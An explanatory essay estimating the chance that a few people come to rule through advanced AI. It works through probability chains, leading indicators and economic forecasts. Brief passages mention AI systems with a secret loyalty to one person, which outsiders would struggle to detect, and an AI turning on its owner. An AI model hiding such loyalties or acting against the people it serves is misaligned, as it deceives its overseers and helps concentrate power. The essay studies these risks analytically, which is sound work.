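Whether policies like these are worth their cost depends partly on how likely a few people are to end up ruling without them. A post from Forethought's newsletter, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. (Nonplus is the author's username on the forum LessWrong.)

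The figure applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, arrives this century. It also depends on developers solving alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Solving alignment makes rule by a few people easier, because a would-be ruler could not use an AI that ignored everyone's orders.

Nonplus guessed some of the chances directly and calculated others with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed guesses. Such a model can expose contradictions among the guesses, but it adds no evidence. Nonplus describes the ranges around the results as wide.

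Heads of government make up most of nonplus's 23%. In the two largest routes, either an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Company leaders account for only about 8%, mainly because their own government would probably notice a company's growing power and could act against it. The order that took Anthropic's best models offline in June fits that reasoning.

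In both of the largest routes, the would-be ruler already commands an army and a police force, and AI removes the need for the people who staff them. Neither route needs an owner who can do without customers, so news about governments should change this estimate more than news about profits. If an AI company defied an order like the one in June and got away with it, 8% would look too low. Chips matter for the autocracy route. Governing Transformative AI reports that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

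In a forum post, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar wrote that some researchers mostly fear people who deliberately seize power, while others mostly fear economic forces that favour a few people who never planned to rule. Those who fear a deliberate seizure disagree about whether the head of an AI laboratory or a head of state is more likely to do it.

The threshold of 25 people also affects what the 23% covers. China's Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, had 24 members when the party last chose it in 2022. A future run by a body of that size would count towards the 23%, but one run by 300 billionaires wouldn't, even though most people would call that rule by a few.

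### Multiplying the steps

The economic argument reaches its end point only if all five of its links hold. The chance of that is the chance of the first link, times the chance of the second if the first holds, and so on. The percentages here are invented.

| Link | Chance if all the earlier links hold | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace human work | 60% | 60% |
| The income goes to the machines' owners | 70% | 42% |
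| Owners stop needing other people | 50% | 21% |
| Ownership narrows to a few | 30% | 6.3% |
| Those few turn economic control into political control | 40% | 2.5% |

The 40% in the last row is the chance that a few owners would rule if they already held nearly everything and needed nobody. The chance that today's billionaires take over a government should be much lower.

Small changes in the inputs make a large difference. If each of the five percentages were ten points higher, the result would be 6.7% instead of 2.5%. Evidence about the least likely link is the most useful. The result would more than triple if we were certain that ownership would narrow, but would rise by less than half if we were certain that income would go to the owners.

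### Links that depend on each other

Multiplying separate estimates of each step, based on today's evidence, gives the wrong overall chance when one cause affects several steps.

Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI research speeds itself up sharply. If it does, there is a 70% chance that one company pulls far ahead, a 70% chance that courts can't keep up, and a 70% chance that officials come to depend on the company's AI. If it doesn't, each of these has a 10% chance. Averaged over both cases, each has a 25% chance. Multiplying those averages puts the chance of all three at about 1.6%, which is too low because the three would tend to happen together. Calculating each case separately and then combining them, 0.25 × 0.7³ + 0.75 × 0.1³, gives almost 9%.

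80,000 Hours expects power grabs, wealth and control over information to depend on one another, since success at any one makes the others easier. The conditions described in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) are also linked. For example, outsiders would find it hardest to detect an AI's secret loyalty to one person if a single company had much better AI than everyone else.

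Dependence between the links can also lower the estimate. Imas, speaking to Patel, cited Andy Hall's observation that a rise in unemployment of about 2% is enough to transform politics. If machines replaced workers quickly, voters might force governments to share out ownership while many people still had jobs and could strike. The first link would then be more likely to hold and the fourth less likely.

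### Routes left out

Multiplying the five links gives an estimate of 2.5% for only one route to extreme concentration. Coups, an autocracy's lead in AI, and an alliance between a president and a company would each add to the total chance. So would a more speculative route that 80,000 Hours describes, in which whoever leads in AI is first to claim resources in space and can then defend them. It isn't clear that being first would bring such an advantage.

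Adding the chances of different routes to extreme concentration can overstate the total. If an autocrat and a company would each have a 10% chance of taking over if the other didn't exist, and those chances are independent, the total is 19% rather than 20%. Both would have succeeded in 1% of cases, but only one can rule.

Turning nonplus's 23% into an overall chance requires the same care. Suppose a reader thinks superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and that developers would then have a 60% chance of solving alignment. Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23 gives a little under 10%, but this leaves out every future without superintelligence. If rule by a few had a 5% chance in those futures, that would add 1.5 percentage points.

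Borretti's *Possible Futures* (2026) lays out the possibilities as a tree of questions. In the Power Concentration branch, superintelligence arrives, people solve alignment, the AI follows its operator's intent instead of an impersonal system of values, and there are a few such AIs. A single superintelligence leads to the World State branch, and a large number lead to MAD World. If superintelligence never arrives but lesser AI still automates almost all jobs, the result is a "Permanent Underclass". An estimate of extreme concentration that counted only the Power Concentration branch would leave out a world state run by twenty officials and a small ruling group above the underclass.

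### Signs to watch

Some of these steps would show up in published figures before they were complete.

| Link | Sign | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace human work | Employment in jobs exposed to AI | No clear effect overall, but a 13% fall in one study of the most exposed early-career jobs |
| Income goes to owners | American labour share | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Owners stop needing other people | Capital share through the whole supply chain, American computers and electronics | About 50% |
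| Ownership narrows | Lead of the best AI models over followers | Some months |
| Ownership narrows | Largest company's share of world output | Below 1% |
| Economic control becomes political | AI companies' share of American federal revenue | Well below 9% |

The evidence on employment is mixed. American unemployment is about 4.1%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026). The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But a Stanford study, described in Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, found a 13% fall in employment among young workers in a few occupations. Both findings could be right, because a fall in such a small group would hardly change the total. The fall might also have causes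 other than AI. Many economists blame high interest rates for rising graduate unemployment, according to Chivers's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026).

Employment is a late indicator of AI's effects. The consulting firm Accenture and Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimated that AI could already automate or assist with 41% of work tasks. But only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, partly because few companies train their staff. The economist Doug Elmendorf told the Gazette that changes in the job market so far have "very little predictive power" for how AI will affect it in five, ten or fifteen years.

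The speed at which labour's share of income falls is more informative than its level. The American share has lost roughly ten percentage points since 2000, or about 0.4 a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which the share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, which is closer to four points a year. The paper's starting point is higher than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 53.0%, so anyone checking its forecast should compare changes, not levels. A fall of 0.4 points a year would be hard to attribute to AI because the share was already falling at that pace, but a fall of four points a year would be hard to explain any other way.

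A less familiar measure is capital's share of income across a product's whole supply chain. Suppose a factory sells a gadget for £100, of which £10 goes to wages, £30 to its owners and £60 to a parts maker. Capital's share at the factory is 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the parts maker pays £40 in wages and its owners keep £20, capital's share of the whole £100 is only 50%. A robot factory can therefore look almost fully automated while its suppliers still need thousands of people. The supply-chain share would approach 100% for a product that no longer needed workers at any stage, so it is the most direct of these signs that owners could do without other people's work.

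A lead in AI measured in months can be misleading if AI is speeding up AI research. A better measure would be the share of the leader's paid work that a follower's model could do.

**Profits and taxes.** The 9% in the table is the share of federal revenue that comes from corporation tax on all companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making losses, so AI developers' share of company profits is negative for now, and their share of corporation tax must be tiny. Nvidia and the cloud companies make large profits, so AI companies' share of both depends heavily on which firms are counted.

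Economists don't collect some of the most useful figures. Imas told Patel that there are no data on which jobs are relational or on consumer demand elasticities, which measure how much more of something people buy as it gets cheaper. Those figures would help economists judge whether spending on human-intrinsic goods could sustain labour's share. He also said that nobody is really tracking which jobs AI creates and destroys, and that O*NET, the American database of the tasks in each occupation, is very low quality and rarely updated. For the last link, the most useful figure might be how many people have to cooperate before a government's orders take effect, but no statistical office publishes that.

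### What forecasters expect

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which asked 2,778 AI researchers, gave 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. A year earlier, a smaller group had given 2060 and 2164. Forecasts that move by 13 and 48 years in one year are weak evidence about any particular decade. Grace and colleagues also told researchers to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. So even an accurate date wouldn't settle whether people would still pay for human work.

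The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 people with strong forecasting records. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists on average gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that can complete years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. They gave a 47% chance of moderate progress.

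Even in the rapid case, economists expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030. They also expected the country to be substantially more unequal, but "not unrecognizably so". Either they doubt that firms could put such AI to use within a few years, or they expect people to find other work.

Forecasts from people close to the technology are much further apart. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, while Goldman Sachs expected a temporary rise of about half a percentage point. Transformer attributes the gap to disagreement about how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head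 of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amodei's prediction could still come true, since its five-year window runs until 2030.

McCrory also helped develop the extreme scenario, in which labour's share falls to 45%. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Korinek and colleagues don't present any scenario as the most likely, but they asked American adults what they expected. The median answers matched the middle scenario, in which output rises by 8% and cognitive employment falls by 4%.

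Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh compared economists' forecasts for the labour market in June 2026. Imas, who described their post to Patel, said they found wide disagreement in every direction. They recommended combining forecasts, for example through prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices reflect what bettors as a group believe. That could work well for next year's labour share, but it would work badly for extreme power concentration, because bettors might have to wait decades for a result and might be unable to enforce payment if independent courts no longer existed.

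All these forecasts cover only jobs, income and wealth. Far fewer people have estimated who would rule, and their estimates differ just as widely. Another LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives more than a 50% chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. A simulation in the post suggests that the time to prevent this runs out around 2027, though the author expects to be wrong in specific ways. The 50% figure isn't directly comparable with nonplus's 23%, since an autocracy could have a ruling class of thousands.

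Some critics distrust all such numbers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two sceptics of technological catastrophe, calls for closely examining the pathways and the assumptions behind figures that only look precise. Nonplus's post does fairly well by that standard because it describes separate routes and the obstacles to each. A reader who gives no weight to the 23% could still use the finding that heads of government matter more than company leaders, because that ranking rests on an argument about who can stop whom.

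### Why power might stay spread out

80,000 Hours thinks the chance of extreme concentration is high enough to be very concerning but far from certain, and gives several reasons why it might not happen:

- AI might never become powerful enough at things like persuasion or AI research to transform politics.
- AI's help with its own development might be too weak to give one company a lasting lead.
- Voters, journalists, courts and today's powerful people all stand to lose, and existing institutions might be strong enough for them to stop it.
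- If people don't trust AI to do what they want, they will use less of it, and a plotter might fear that it would turn on its owner.

It adds that progress might come more from the computing used while a model answers and less from very expensive training. More companies could then afford to compete at the frontier.

Most of these reasons don't conflict with nonplus's estimate. The 23% is conditional on superintelligence, which rules out the first reason, and on solved alignment, which largely rules out the fear that AI would turn on its owner. A person who finds those two reasons convincing can accept the 23% and still think the overall chance is small. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the third reason, whether people who now have power would notice in time and resist. They may notice a company gaining power, because its growth shows up in prices, profits and headlines. But a head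 of government who replaces officials and soldiers with obedient machines could describe every step as an efficiency saving.
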